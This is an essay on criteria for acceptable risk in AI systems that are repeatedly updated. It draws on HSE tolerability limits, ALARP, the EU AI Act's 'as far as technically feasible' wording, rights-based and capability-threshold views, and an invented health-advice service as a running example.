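# Defining acceptable risk for AI systems that are repeatedly updated: equilibrium and resilience criteria

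## What acceptable risk means when a system keeps changing

An acceptable risk is one that someone may impose, on some stated ground, without reducing it further or justifying it again. Engineers and regulators developed the idea for reactors, machinery and other products that mostly change slowly once in use. AI systems change faster, since a developer may retrain the model, rewrite its instructions, connect it to new tools or loosen a filter, sometimes every few weeks. Any of these changes can make harm more or less likely. A finding that the system was acceptably safe at release therefore does not show that the current version is acceptably safe, or that the whole series of changes that led to it should be accepted.

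### Harm, hazard, risk and safety

*Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for people who draft safety standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. That probability depends on people's exposure to the hazard, whether the hazardous event happens, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm.

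For an AI service that answers health questions, a wrong dose in an answer is a hazard. The risk depends on how many people ask about doses, how often the service gets one wrong, and how often a pharmacist or a wary patient catches the mistake. Deleting a line that tells users to check doses with a pharmacist would probably raise the risk, even though the model's accuracy would not change.

Safety can be defined as freedom from unacceptable risk. The classic statement of this view is William Lowrance's *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976), which argues that scientists can estimate how large a risk is, but that the public or its representatives should judge whether it is acceptable, and so whether the thing is safe. The first edition of the ISO/IEC standards guide defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) adopts this definition and specifies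 that the harm is "caused by the use of AI". This makes safety a property of the system in its setting, including the staff, equipment and users around it, rather than of a model alone.

For Habli, anyone who calls a risk acceptable has to say to whom it is acceptable and given what other considerations. Neither can be determined from a number. *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, a paper on how people measure and appraise technological risks, argues that it matters whether someone trying to earn themselves a fortune exposes themselves or somebody else to a danger, even if the expected harm is the same. Similarly, an update that keeps the overall error rate steady but shifts errors from adults to children may change how acceptable the risk is without changing its size.

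The list of harms also needs to be set before counting starts. Safety engineers have traditionally counted damage to health, property and the environment. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, argue that "safety" in AI has spread outwards, to systemic injustice and existential risk, and downwards, to milder harms such as those to mental wellbeing. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, includes undesirable effects on society and on the success of a mission. There are decent reasons for both a wide list and a narrow one, but if the list grows between versions of a system, the count of harms can rise even if the system's behaviour hasn't changed.

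### Acceptable and tolerable

ISO/IEC treat "acceptable risk" and "tolerable risk" as synonyms. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of workplace and industrial risk, distinguishes between them, and its usage is more helpful for systems that change. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992) describes accepting a risk as taking it "pretty well as it is". Tolerating a risk means living with it for some benefit, trusting that somebody is controlling it properly, while keeping it under review and reducing it where possible. HSE gives death by lightning, a chance of about one in ten million a year, as an example of a risk that people treat as negligible.

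HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the scheme beyond nuclear power. It adds that operators should keep monitoring their controls in case the risk changes, even where the risk is so low that further precautions would be grossly disproportionate. The scheme is still current. In June 2025, HSE wrote that it was moving the framework to web pages and did not intend to change its principles.

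Risk is tolerable only under certain conditions, for example that it is temporary, reversible or still being reduced. A raised error rate may be tolerable for two weeks while engineers fix the fault, but unacceptable if it persists. A criterion that doesn't distinguish tolerable from acceptable risk must either rule out the temporary rise or allow a lasting one.

### An invented example

Suppose a health-advice service gives 1,000,000 answers a year. At release, 1 in every 1,000 answers is seriously harmful, or 1,000 a year. The developer updates the service monthly and has set a hard limit of 1.5 seriously harmful answers per 1,000, which no version may exceed, regardless of how earlier versions performed. The service replaced a telephone line whose staff gave seriously harmful advice 2 times in 1,000. These figures are invented for illustration.

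| | Harmful answers per 1,000 | Per year | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service at release | 1.0 | 1,000 | about 83 |
| Hard limit | 1.5 | 1,500 | 125 |
| Former telephone service | 2.0 | 2,000 | about 167 |

The yearly and monthly figures assume the same volume of questions throughout. Even in this simple example, a version at 1.8 per 1,000 would be safer than the telephone line but still break the hard limit. The example also treats the rate as known, whereas in practice the developer would have to estimate it from a sample of answers. "Seriously harmful" would also cover injuries of very different severity.

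### What counts as an update

An update is any change to a deployed system that can alter its behaviour, and a version is the system as it stands between two updates. The model is only one part that can change. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists model updates, retraining, data refreshes, new tools and changes to scaffolding (the software that surrounds and steers a model). *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) adds altered thresholds, redesigned interfaces and changed human oversight, if these changes affect the outputs or what the outputs mean to users.

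| Update | In the health-advice service | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A newer model takes over, or the old one gets further training | The developer, if it trains its own model; otherwise the supplier |
| Data | New treatment guidelines for the model to search | The developer, or the firm that sells it the data |
| Prompts and workflow | A longer list of symptoms that lead to "call an ambulance" | The developer |
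| Tools | A link to a pharmacy database | The developer adds the link; the database's owner can change what lies behind it |
| Filters and settings | A lower threshold for refusing to answer | The developer, except for filters inside a rented model |
| Interface and oversight | A nurse reads one answer in fifty, where she used to read one in ten | The developer, or the clinic that uses the service |
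| Self-revision | The system edits its own instructions after feedback | The system, within whatever bounds the developer has set |

A developer can schedule its own changes and test them before they go live, but it may not be able to do this with changes made by a supplier. The supplier of a rented model can alter it without changing the product name, and the developer may first notice when the model gives an odd answer. Habli points out that companies deploying general-purpose AI often lack the access to the model and its training data that they would need to assess the likelihood of harm, so they might learn little even if the supplier announced a change. The health-advice service may therefore run as more than twelve versions a year, including some that its developer did not count.

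Some designs reduce the need to recheck a system after each update. In *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026) study AI agents that run statistical tests. They can bound the error rate regardless of which language model picks the analysis path, provided that every run must follow one of a fixed set of paths and fixed code computes the decision at the end of each. A provider's update that doesn't change the paths therefore needs no new check. A service that gives free-text health advice has no fixed set of decisions, so its developer could use this method only for parts of the service, such as a dose calculator.

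### Why a judgement made at release lapses

The simplest reason is that the evidence was about a different system. Sun and colleagues cite an earlier result for an agent meant to raise false positives in at most 10% of cases. When its developers replaced Claude Sonnet 3.5 with Claude Haiku 3.5, the estimated rate on one benchmark rose from 0.082 to 0.780. Those models are now old, but the problem also appeared with a newer one. In Sun and colleagues' own experiments, Claude Sonnet 5.5 was asked to safely make two statistical agents more powerful and more automatic, and it proposed ten successive updates to each. Without the researchers' proposed check, false-positive rates reached 0.098 and 0.183 against a target of 0.05, while with it they stayed at or below 0.045. These are narrow tasks for which researchers can simulate thousands of cases with known answers. They can't do that as cleanly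 for health advice, so I expect a bad update there to be harder to spot, though not necessarily more common.

Risk can grow through small changes as well as large jumps. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns that small capability gains and new tools that each look insignificant can together make a system notably riskier than the version that was assessed.

A system's surroundings can also change while the system stays the same. Kapusta and colleagues expect performance to change after deployment because the AI or the situations it encounters change, and they make any declaration of assurance conditional on continued upkeep. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the report of a workshop on estimating AI risk, similarly notes that risk models rely on assumptions about, for example, how often attackers attempt an attack, how much expertise each step takes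 and how well defences work, and that these assumptions can become outdated even if the system isn't updated.

Users are part of the surroundings too, and over months they learn when to trust a system and when to check it. Ferrario and Hatherley argue that an unannounced change undermines this learning, since users go on treating the system as if it were the old version. Suppose the health-advice service used to be weak on drug interactions and strong on rashes, and an update reverses the two. The average error rate could stay at 1.0 per 1,000 while harm goes up, because regular users would still check the advice on drug interactions and trust the advice on rashes. Testing only the system's output would not detect this increase in harm.

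Finally, the standard for acceptable risk can itself change. ISO/IEC ask for regular review of the tolerable level, especially when new technology or knowledge makes improvement affordable, which would normally lower the limits. AI developers have also loosened their own limits. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes to frontier developers' safety frameworks, records one framework in which the consequence of a "high" risk finding went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", provided that the mitigations bring the risk down to moderate or lower. The developer disclosed this in its change log. In another case, xAI's criterion for deployment had been a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on a test named MASK; the later text has acceptance criteria for each identified risk, with a margin of security. Revisions like these may be sensible, but they mean that a system may still meet its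 developer's criterion only because the criterion changed.

### One version, the whole series, or the process

A risk criterion can apply to a single version of a system, to the series of versions, or to the process that produces them. People often conflate these, but they can lead to different conclusions about whether the risk is acceptable.

Suppose the rate of harmful answers in the health-advice service rises by 0.04 per 1,000 with every monthly update, from 1.04 after the first to 1.48 after the twelfth. All twelve versions are under the hard limit of 1.5, so each meets a criterion for versions. But the year's total is 1,260 harmful answers, which would fail a criterion for the series that allowed, say, 1,100 a year. If instead the rate is 0.8 for eleven months and 2.4 for one, the total is about 933, fewer than the release rate would have produced. That year meets the criterion for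 the series, but the version with a rate of 2.4 is well over the hard limit.

A series criterion can also limit the chance that a bad version ever gets through. Sun and colleagues show why checking each update to the same standard does not do this. If each bad candidate independently has a probability $\eta$ of passing the check, the probability that at least one of $G$ bad candidates passes is $1 - (1 - \eta)^G$. With a 5% chance of a miss and twelve bad candidates, this is about 46%. Twelve bad candidates is a pessimistic case, since most updates are presumably not bad, but the probability approaches 1 as bad candidates accumulate.

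Judging the process means asking how the developer chooses, tests, releases and withdraws updates. A regulator can do this before the versions exist, which is a great practical advantage. Under the US Food and Drug Administration's framework for medical software, as Ferrario and Hatherley describe it, a manufacturer sets out in advance which changes it expects to make and how it will control them. But a careful process can still produce a bad version, and luck can keep a careless process from producing one for years. A process criterion therefore needs to state what the process should achieve, and that has to be a limit on individual versions, on the series, or on both. Sun and colleagues' method combines criteria for the process, the versions and the series. It is a procedure that guarantees a small probability, over the system's lifetime, that any version it approves has too high an error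 rate.

### Equilibrium and resilience

Under an equilibrium criterion, updating is acceptable as long as risk stays near, or returns to, a stated reference level. For the health-advice service, the obvious reference level is the rate at release, 1.0 per 1,000. A month at 1.2 might be acceptable if the rate came back down in the following months, but a slow rise that never came back down would not be.

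Under a resilience criterion, updating is acceptable as long as the people responsible can absorb a bad update, notice it and correct it before harm passes a stated limit. Suppose the March version gives harmful answers at a rate of 3.0 per 1,000. If staff notice within a week and restore the February version, whose rate was 1.0, the bad update causes about 38 extra harmful answers. If it runs all month, it causes about 167. Habli offers a similar, alternative definition of safety as protection from unacceptable risk through constant technical and social adjustment.

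"Equilibrium" has several unrelated meanings that are easy to assume by mistake. In game theory it is a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. In moral philosophy, "reflective equilibrium" is a method of adjusting principles, judgements and background facts until they fit together. AI safety writing sometimes uses the phrase in that sense, including in a diagram in Habli's paper about the fair distribution of benefits and risks. In physics, a system in stable equilibrium returns to its original state by itself after a small push. This last meaning is the most misleading, because nothing in an AI system pulls its rate of harmful answers back to 1.0. If the rate returns, it is usually because someone noticed the change and acted on it.

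## Grounds for calling a level of harm acceptable

An equilibrium criterion needs a reference level of risk, and a resilience criterion needs a limit on total harm. Both numbers need justification, and regulators and philosophers have proposed several grounds. The choice of ground matters for a system that keeps changing because some grounds rule out an update that makes the system slightly worse, while others allow it.

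### A fixed numerical limit

On this ground, a risk above a stated figure is unacceptable, whatever its benefits. HSE published the best-known figures in 1992, for nuclear power stations and other large plants. Each figure is a person's chance of dying from the risk in a year.

| Chance per year | What HSE used it for | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most that any large group of workers should bear | Roughly the highest risk that large groups of British workers ordinarily accepted |
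| 1 in 10,000 | The most that any member of the public should bear from a large plant | A tenth of the figure for workers, and about the average risk of dying in traffic |
| 1 in 100,000 | A benchmark for new nuclear power stations | A proposal from the inquiry into the Hinkley Point station, which HSE thought new stations could achieve |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | The level below which operators need not consider paying for further improvements | About the risk of electrocution at home, which doesn't change how people behave |

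The main reason for a fixed limit is to protect the people in most danger. A power station's neighbours bear most of its risk while its electricity goes to everyone, so without a limit a large enough total benefit could justify almost any risk to the neighbours. Inspectors can also check a number more easily than an argument that the benefits justify the risk.

Critics reply that the numbers look more objective than they are. HSE based them largely on risks that people already ran at work, on the road and at home, so their validity depends on those comparisons. The tenfold gap between workers and the public looks like a round-number judgement rather than a calculation. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues criticise how industry uses such targets. However, HSE called its risk figures "unavoidably broad estimates" and expected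 the risks at most plants to be well below the ceiling.

HSE's figures also don't carry over directly to the health-advice service, whose developer counts seriously harmful answers rather than deaths. At 1.0 harmful answers per 1,000, a user who asks ten questions a year has about a 1 in 100 chance of getting at least one. For this user, the service would meet HSE's ceiling for the public only if no more than about 1 in 100 of the harmful answers were fatal. Someone with a chronic illness who asks a hundred questions a year runs roughly ten times the risk, so a limit on the rate per answer protects heavy users less than it seems to.

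A fixed limit stays the same when the system changes. This makes it hard to argue around, which is an advantage if the developer is under pressure to release. But it gives no reason to object to an increase that stays below the limit, such as a rise in the rate from 1.0 to 1.49.

### As low as reasonably practicable

Between HSE's ceiling and its lowest figure, a risk is tolerable only if the operator has reduced it "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The legal test comes from a 1949 English case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, under which an operator must take a precaution unless the money, time or trouble involved is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. A precaution is therefore still compulsory when its burden somewhat exceeds its benefit. Bampton (2025) explains in a talk on ALARP that the operator must make this comparison before any accident happens and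 subtract its own gains, such as lower repair bills, from the cost of the precaution.

The rationale for ALARP is that whoever creates a risk is responsible for managing it, which the UK government's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT* describes as the founding principle of British safety law. The most common complaint is that nobody knows how much precaution is enough. HSE says that the courts have given little guidance on what the test means, and there is no agreed figure for how many times the benefit a cost must be before it is "grossly" disproportionate. Many people in the nuclear industry told the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), a government-appointed review of nuclear regulation, that this should be reconsidered. The taskforce found that the current interpretation encourages risk aversion and adds cost and delay. A defender of ALARP can answer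 that the vagueness is useful because the duty grows as technology makes more precautions affordable, while a fixed number would have to be revised.

ALARP also sets no upper limit on risk, so an operator could do everything practicable and still be running something too dangerous to allow. British spaceflight rules address this by adding a second test. According to the UK government's *Principles and guidelines for the spaceflight regulator in assessing ALARP*, the applicant must show that risks are ALARP, and the regulator must separately decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

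The operator of a system that keeps changing might use ALARP to argue that removing an existing precaution would save enough money to justify the extra risk. Safety engineers call this "reverse ALARP", and OGUK's *Guidelines on Risk Related Decision Making* (2022), written for the offshore oil and gas industry, has a section on avoiding it. In a circular to its inspectors that it has since replaced, HSE likewise ruled out accepting a cheaper option that gives less protection. If AI developers followed the same practice, the health-advice service could not delete the line telling users to check doses with a pharmacist merely because shorter answers cost less to generate.

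### "As far as possible" in the EU AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act would have required providers of high-risk AI systems to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development, which is a stricter test than ALARP. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) traces this phrase to European rules on medical devices. Those rules now define the phrase as reducing risk as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, but the Commission's proposal left that definition out.

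The phrase "as far as possible" had already caused trouble for makers of medical devices. In 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard that treated it as similar to ALARP. The revised European version required manufacturers to reduce all risks without taking economic considerations into account. The bodies that certify devices then reported that they no longer knew when manufacturers could stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised clients to keep weighing costs, but in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino conclude that the strict test was unworkable, because a developer can always add one more precaution, and that it encouraged companies to hide their reasoning.

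They prefer the European Parliament's draft, which required that the remaining risk be "reasonably judged to be acceptable" and replaced "possible" with "technically feasible". They acknowledge the strong objection that engineers would be making value judgements on behalf of companies that profit from low safety costs. They think guidance from regulators and involvement of the people affected could overcome this objection.

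The Act as adopted in 2024 is a compromise. Article 9 uses Parliament's phrase in requiring providers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" through design and development. The Council, which represents the member states, limited the article to risks that a provider can reasonably mitigate through design, development or technical information. Parliament's version required the remaining risk to be reasonably judged acceptable, but the final text drops "reasonably". It refers to "an appropriate balance" in carrying out the measures but does not explicitly mention cost, so the argument about whether cost counts could easily start again.

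On a strict reading of this wording, each version that achieves a lower rate of harm would tighten the standard for later ones. When a system is new, nobody can be sure how low its risk could go. Once one version has achieved 1.0 harmful answers per 1,000, though, that rate is clearly feasible, at least for the same kinds of question.

### Comparison with risks that people already accept

Another approach is to judge a risk against those people already accept. Chauncey Starr, an American engineer, popularized this idea in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). He compared accident statistics with the benefits of various activities, and estimated that people accept risks about a thousand times greater from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones with similar benefits. French railway engineers use a simpler comparison called GAMAB, from the French for "globally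 at least as good". It requires a new transport system to be at least as safe overall as an equivalent existing one.

Comparisons like these don't require putting a price on injury, and they draw on decisions that society has had time to correct. In *The Acceptability and the Tolerability of Societal Risks*, Murphy and Gardoni (2007) accept that this gives past standards some weight, but object that the comparisons don't require anyone to justify those standards. People may have tolerated a danger because they didn't know about it, or because those it harmed had no power. Better technology can also make an old risk inexcusable. The best reply is probably to treat the existing system's level of harm as a minimum standard. Doing worse would need special justification, but meeting the standard wouldn't prove that the risk is acceptable.

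When a system changes, whether its level of harm is acceptable depends on what it is compared with. The health-advice service has been safer than the telephone line since release and would remain so if its rate of harm nearly doubled. AI developers make a similar comparison when they assess marginal risk, the risk that a system adds relative to a chosen baseline. If the baseline is instead the latest version, the standard changes with every update.

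### Rights and consent

Risk comparisons and cost-benefit analysis can both justify endangering one person for the benefit of others. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson rejects this reasoning in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He starts from a right not to have other people put one's health or property at risk, and asks what could override that right.

Consent can make a risk acceptable, as when a patient understands the risks of an operation and agrees to it. But for risks that many people share, requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto. Hansson warns that this would produce a "society of stalemates", in which nobody could build a road. *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* (van de Poel, 2025) quotes his alternative, that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if and only if it belongs to an "equitable social system of risk-taking" that works to that person's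 advantage. For example, two neighbours may drive past each other's houses if both are allowed to and both are better off for having roads.

It's hard to say when a whole system of risk-taking is equitable, and Hansson's criterion gives no number, but some arrangements clearly fail it. If a parent asks the health-advice service about a child's fever, the child bears the risk without having agreed to it. The arrangement can still be fair to the child if the service gives families good advice quickly, but not if the developer saves money by testing less on questions about children.

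Updates are a bigger problem for consent than for Hansson's criterion. A user who accepted the service in January agreed at most to the January version, and a clause saying that the service may change gives them no information about how much riskier it might become. Hansson's criterion can cover later versions without fresh agreement, as long as the people exposed still benefit on fair terms. Under a framework by Maheshwari and Nyholm, which van de Poel also lists, a risk is wrong if it lets whoever imposes it exercise arbitrary power over the safe options open to others. A developer comes close to exercising such power when it replaces a safer version without telling users and offers no way back to it.

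### Two thresholds, with time and reversibility built in

These grounds mostly leave out how long a risk lasts, but Murphy and Gardoni include duration in their criterion. They wrote about hazards such as earthquakes, floods and pollution, which they judge by the effect on people's capabilities, a term from the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. A capability is a real opportunity to do or be something valuable, such as to be healthy or to have shelter.

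They set two thresholds for people's capabilities after a hazard: an acceptable level and a lower, absolute minimum. Capabilities should not fall below the acceptable level. If they do, this can still be tolerable as long as it is temporary and reversible and capabilities stay above the minimum. Falling below the minimum is intolerable even for a short time. For example, after an earthquake it is tolerable for families to spend the emergency period in temporary housing, but not to be homeless at all or to remain in temporary housing for a prolonged period.

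In symbols, let $C_j$ be the expected level of capability $j$ in the population after the hazard, $a_j$ the acceptable level and $m_j$ the absolute minimum, where $m_j < a_j$. The outcome is:

- acceptable if $C_j \geq a_j$ for every capability;
- tolerable, if temporary and reversible, when at least one $C_j < a_j$ but every $C_j \geq m_j$;
- intolerable if any $C_j < m_j$.

Since nobody knows in advance how bad the hazard will be, Murphy and Gardoni calculate the probability of each outcome. A risk is acceptable if the probability of falling below the acceptable level is small enough. A risk that fails this test may still be tolerable if the fall would be temporary and reversible and the probability of falling below the absolute minimum is small enough.

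They also describe a simpler version that adds all the capabilities into one index, but note that good housing could then cancel out ruined health. Testing each capability separately prevents this. Because $C_j$ is an average, they would also repeat the calculation for different regions and social groups to check that none is systematically worse off.

When this is applied to AI updates, "reversible" describes what happens to the people, not the system. Suppose a bad update to the health-advice service is live for two weeks before the developer restores the earlier version. The rate of harmful answers returns to its earlier level. If the bad advice gave someone a rash, that person recovers too, but if it led to an overdose that destroyed someone's kidneys, restoring the old version doesn't help them. A short-lived rise in the rate is therefore tolerable on this view only if most of the extra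 harms are ones people recover from and the chance of falling below the absolute minimum stays very small.

Frequent updates also make "temporary" harder to apply. If each of twelve monthly updates raises risk for two weeks before engineers fix it, every episode is brief, but the service spends 24 weeks of the year at raised risk. A developer using the two thresholds would need to limit the total time at raised risk as well as the length of each episode.

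The approach's main weakness is that it leaves the hardest numbers undecided. Murphy and Gardoni would let democratic processes set the thresholds and decide how small a probability must be to be acceptable, and they don't specify how long "temporary" is. They defend this by comparing it to constitutional rights, which courts in different countries make specific in different ways. Leaving the numbers open seems reasonable for a country planning for earthquakes over decades, but a developer releasing an AI update next week needs them set beforehand.

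### One update, several verdicts

Suppose a supplier offers the health-advice service a newer model that costs £400,000 a year less to run (another invented figure) but raises the rate of seriously harmful answers from 1.0 to 1.3 per 1,000. That means 300 more harmful answers a year, or 25 more a month. Everything else about the service stays the same.

| Ground | Does the update pass? |
|---|---|
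| Fixed limit of 1.5 per 1,000 | Yes |
| ALARP | Probably not: keeping the old model prevents harmful answers for about £1,300 each |
| "As far as technically feasible", read strictly | No: the old model shows that 1.0 is feasible |
| At least as safe as the telephone line (2.0) | Yes |
| At least as safe as the version at release (1.0) | No |
| Informed consent | Only if users know about the rise and can refuse it |
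| Hansson's equitable system | Only if the people exposed get a fair share of the benefit |
| Murphy and Gardoni's thresholds | Not as a permanent change, if 1.0 only just met the acceptable level; perhaps for a short time, if the harms are reversible |

Whether the update meets ALARP depends on the value placed on preventing a seriously harmful answer. If the developer had to spend up to three times the value of the harm it could prevent, it could defend the update only by valuing the prevention of each such answer at less than about £440, which would be hard to argue when the harm might be a hospital stay. The factor of three is also only an illustration.

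Benefits to users could change this result. Fraser and Bello y Villarino point out that precautions can reduce usefulness as well as cost money, which is why we don't all drive at 5 km per hour. If the new model let the service help many people it now turns away, who would otherwise get worse advice or none, then keeping the old model would also leave some people in worse health. The update might then pass under both ALARP and Hansson's criterion.

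The update passes most easily under the fixed limit and the comparison with the telephone line, neither of which depends on the system's own history. The tests it fails outright use the old version as evidence of what the developer can achieve. A developer allowed to choose its ground after seeing the result could therefore get almost any update approved, so it needs to commit to a ground, or a combination of grounds, before testing the update.

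### Who should set the limit

HSE wrote in 1992 that final judgements about tolerable risk belong to the people who bear the risk and not to experts alone. The simplest way to follow this would be to ask those people, or to see whether they keep using the service, which would measure social acceptance, or what people put up with. Taebi (2016), in *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability*, argues that policymakers should not rely on social acceptance alone. Ethical acceptability is a separate judgement about whether the risk is justified.

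Taebi's example is a nuclear waste repository that several countries would share. When a risk crosses borders or generations, studies of acceptance can miss important ethical issues, partly because future people can't answer a survey. Purely ethical analysis usually leaves out what the people affected think. Taebi therefore wants policymakers to combine the two kinds of analysis.

If users don't know that an update has raised the risk, their continued use of the health-advice service is weak evidence even that they accept it. They may also get used to a worse service, so a developer that surveys them after each small decline might find them content every time. Murphy and Gardoni mention a similar problem in measuring welfare, where people in extreme poverty may learn to expect little and then appear satisfied.

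Leaving the decision to experts also has problems. Murphy and Gardoni say that experts estimate probabilities better than the public but may follow their clients' wishes without stating the values behind their advice. Rae, Megone and colleagues (2015), in *The Ethics of Acceptable Safety*, add that an engineer's contract may not cover all of the engineer's moral responsibilities. An engineer hired to test the new model's accuracy, for instance, might have no formal way to report that users have stopped checking its answers.

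### Reflective equilibrium and its limits

Taebi proposes using wide reflective equilibrium to combine public views with ethical analysis. This is the philosopher John Rawls's method of adjusting principles, judgements about cases and background theories to fit one another.

For example, the developer of the health-advice service might start from the principle that any version under 1.5 per 1,000 is acceptable. An update then raises the rate from 1.0 to 4.0 for questions about children, which make up a tenth of the total, and leaves other questions at 1.0. The overall rate is 1.3, so the update is acceptable under the principle, but most people would judge it wrong. This judgement is supported by the background fact that a small dosing error can do more damage in a small child. The developer could bring the principle back into line with the judgement by adding a separate limit for children.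 If the extra errors turned out to be mostly trivial ones that testers had mislabelled, the judgement should be revised instead.

In *Rawls's Wide Reflective Equilibrium as a Method for Engaged Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2018), Neelke Doorn and Taebi find three difficulties in using the method for technological risks. First, it is unclear how to turn abstract background theories into principles that apply to a particular technology. Second, participants must be open to changing their minds, and somebody has to decide who takes part, which raises questions of power. Third, it is hard to tell whether the participants have reached an equilibrium. This last problem is severe when a system is updated monthly, because the facts may change before the discussion has finished.

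Another difficulty is that participants may revise the hard safety limit just as they may revise anything else. *Bioethics as a language game* quotes the bioethicist John Arras, who says the method has "no privileged beliefs". *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* acknowledges that it isn't clear how to decide whether a theory or an intuition should change when they conflict. If people have grown used to a higher error rate, they could come to judge it acceptable and raise the limit to match, leaving their judgements and the limit fully consistent.

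### When the ground itself is uncertain

A developer could be sure of the facts about an update and still not know which ground is right. Van de Poel calls this moral uncertainty. One popular proposal is to give each moral theory a weight that reflects one's confidence in it, score each option under each theory, and choose the option with the highest weighted total. If $p_i$ is the confidence in theory $i$ and $c_{m,i}$ is the score of option $m$ under that theory, the total is

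$$c_m = \sum_i p_i c_{m,i}$$

Van de Poel applies this method to a government choosing between no lockdown, a partial lockdown and a full lockdown in a pandemic. The government gives utilitarianism a weight of 0.3, a social justice theory 0.5 and libertarianism 0.2. With his illustrative scores, a full lockdown wins with 31 points against 26 for each alternative. But a partial lockdown wins when he uses only the order in which each theory ranks the options, and no lockdown wins under a rule that avoids the worst possible score. The result therefore depends heavily on how the government combines the theories' assessments, a technical choice that most citizens would never hear about.

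Van de Poel has two main objections to using a weighted total of scores from different moral views. There may be no common scale for comparing a utilitarian's score with a libertarian's, and a calculation doesn't give the people affected a moral reason for the decision. A defender could reply that people accept the results of votes, which don't give them such a reason either. Van de Poel answers that elections have a democratic legitimacy that one decision-maker's private weights lack. His answer seems right when a private company is deciding how much risk its users should bear.

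Van de Poel would instead weigh moral uncertainty alongside other considerations from the start. It can be a reason to take extra precautions or to prefer a decision that can be adjusted later. He also suggests imagining the possible outcomes and trying to avoid any that some credible moral view would find unacceptable. For the cheaper model, this might mean testing it with a small group of users who know about the rise and can stay on the old version. But he admits that sometimes no option will satisfy every view, and that he has not worked out a complete procedure. A developer would still need a default for those cases, and keeping the old version is a natural one as long as it still works and is safe.

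### Revising a limit or loosening it

A limit can change for good reasons, such as new evidence that a harm is worse than people thought or a new treatment that makes it less serious. But a developer who simply wants to release a product can offer the same reasons.

Suppose a version of the health-advice service tests at 1.6 per 1,000, above the hard limit of 1.5. The developer proposes raising the limit to 1.8, saying that a fifth of the answers its testers marked as seriously harmful were not serious. If this is true, the developer should correct the measurements rather than raise the limit. After the correction, the new version's rate falls to 1.28 and it passes. The original version's rate at release also falls, from 1.0 to 0.8, so the new version is still 60% worse. Raising the limit would hide this and leave room for later versions to get worse.

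It therefore helps to ask whether the developer would have made the same change if no version had been waiting for approval, and whether it would have tightened the limit if the evidence had pointed the other way. The ALARP rule that an operator must do its calculations before the accident suggests that a revised limit should apply only to versions that nobody has tested yet. Someone who doesn't profit from the release should approve the change, and the developer should publish its reasons and say which earlier verdicts the new limit would have changed. A company could follow all these steps and still make a bad decision, but outsiders would notice it more easily.

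Britain is revising how it applies its nuclear limits, and the case is hard to classify. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce was asked for reforms that would speed up delivery "without compromising safety". Its *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) recommended that the government, not individual regulators, define the national standard for tolerable risk. In a statement to Parliament, also titled *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, the energy minister (Shanks, 2026) accepted the finding that the system was "overly cautious" and promised to maintain high safety standards. According to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*, the government planned to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation and to appoint an independent panel, due to report by June 2026, on how the nuclear sector applies HSE's framework.

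The public reports, the independent panel and the use of legislation are reasons to call this a genuine revision, but the review began from concerns about cost and delay, and the government that would define tolerable risk also wants the power stations built. World Nuclear News' *Radical reforms needed to UK nuclear regulation, says taskforce* reports that another aim is to bring Britain into line with the rest of the world. That is a weak reason by itself, because countries differ widely. TÜV Rheinland's *Societal risk criteria* finds that regulators' upper limits for accidents that could kill many people at once differ by a factor of more than 100. It would be better to test the revision by applying the old and new definitions of "grossly disproportionate" to the same designs. The government will have kept its promise if the new definition removes only paperwork and precautions that barely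 reduce risk, but it will have loosened the standard if the calculated risk to neighbours rises noticeably.

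## Keeping risk near a reference level: equilibrium criteria

A hard limit on the rate of harm still allows the rate to climb slowly, as long as it stays below the limit. An equilibrium criterion is meant to prevent this by requiring the rate to stay near a reference level and return to it after a bad update. Ecologists, mathematicians and safety engineers have all studied this kind of return, and their ideas can help a developer write a quantitative rule.

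### What it means to return

In *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (1973), the ecologist C. S. Holling defined stability as a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance. The faster it returns and the less it fluctuates, the more stable it is. In *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (1996), he called this property "engineering resilience" and measured it by resistance to disturbance and speed of return. He distinguished it from "ecological resilience", the amount of disturbance a system can absorb before it turns into a different kind of system.

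One service can have more resistance than another but return more slowly. Suppose a bad update raises the health-advice service's rate from 1.0 to only 1.1 harmful answers per 1,000, because pharmacists catch most of the extra errors, but the rate stays there for six months. A second service's rate jumps to 1.6 and is back at 1.0 after one month. Each service gives about 50 extra harmful answers, but only the second breaks the hard limit.

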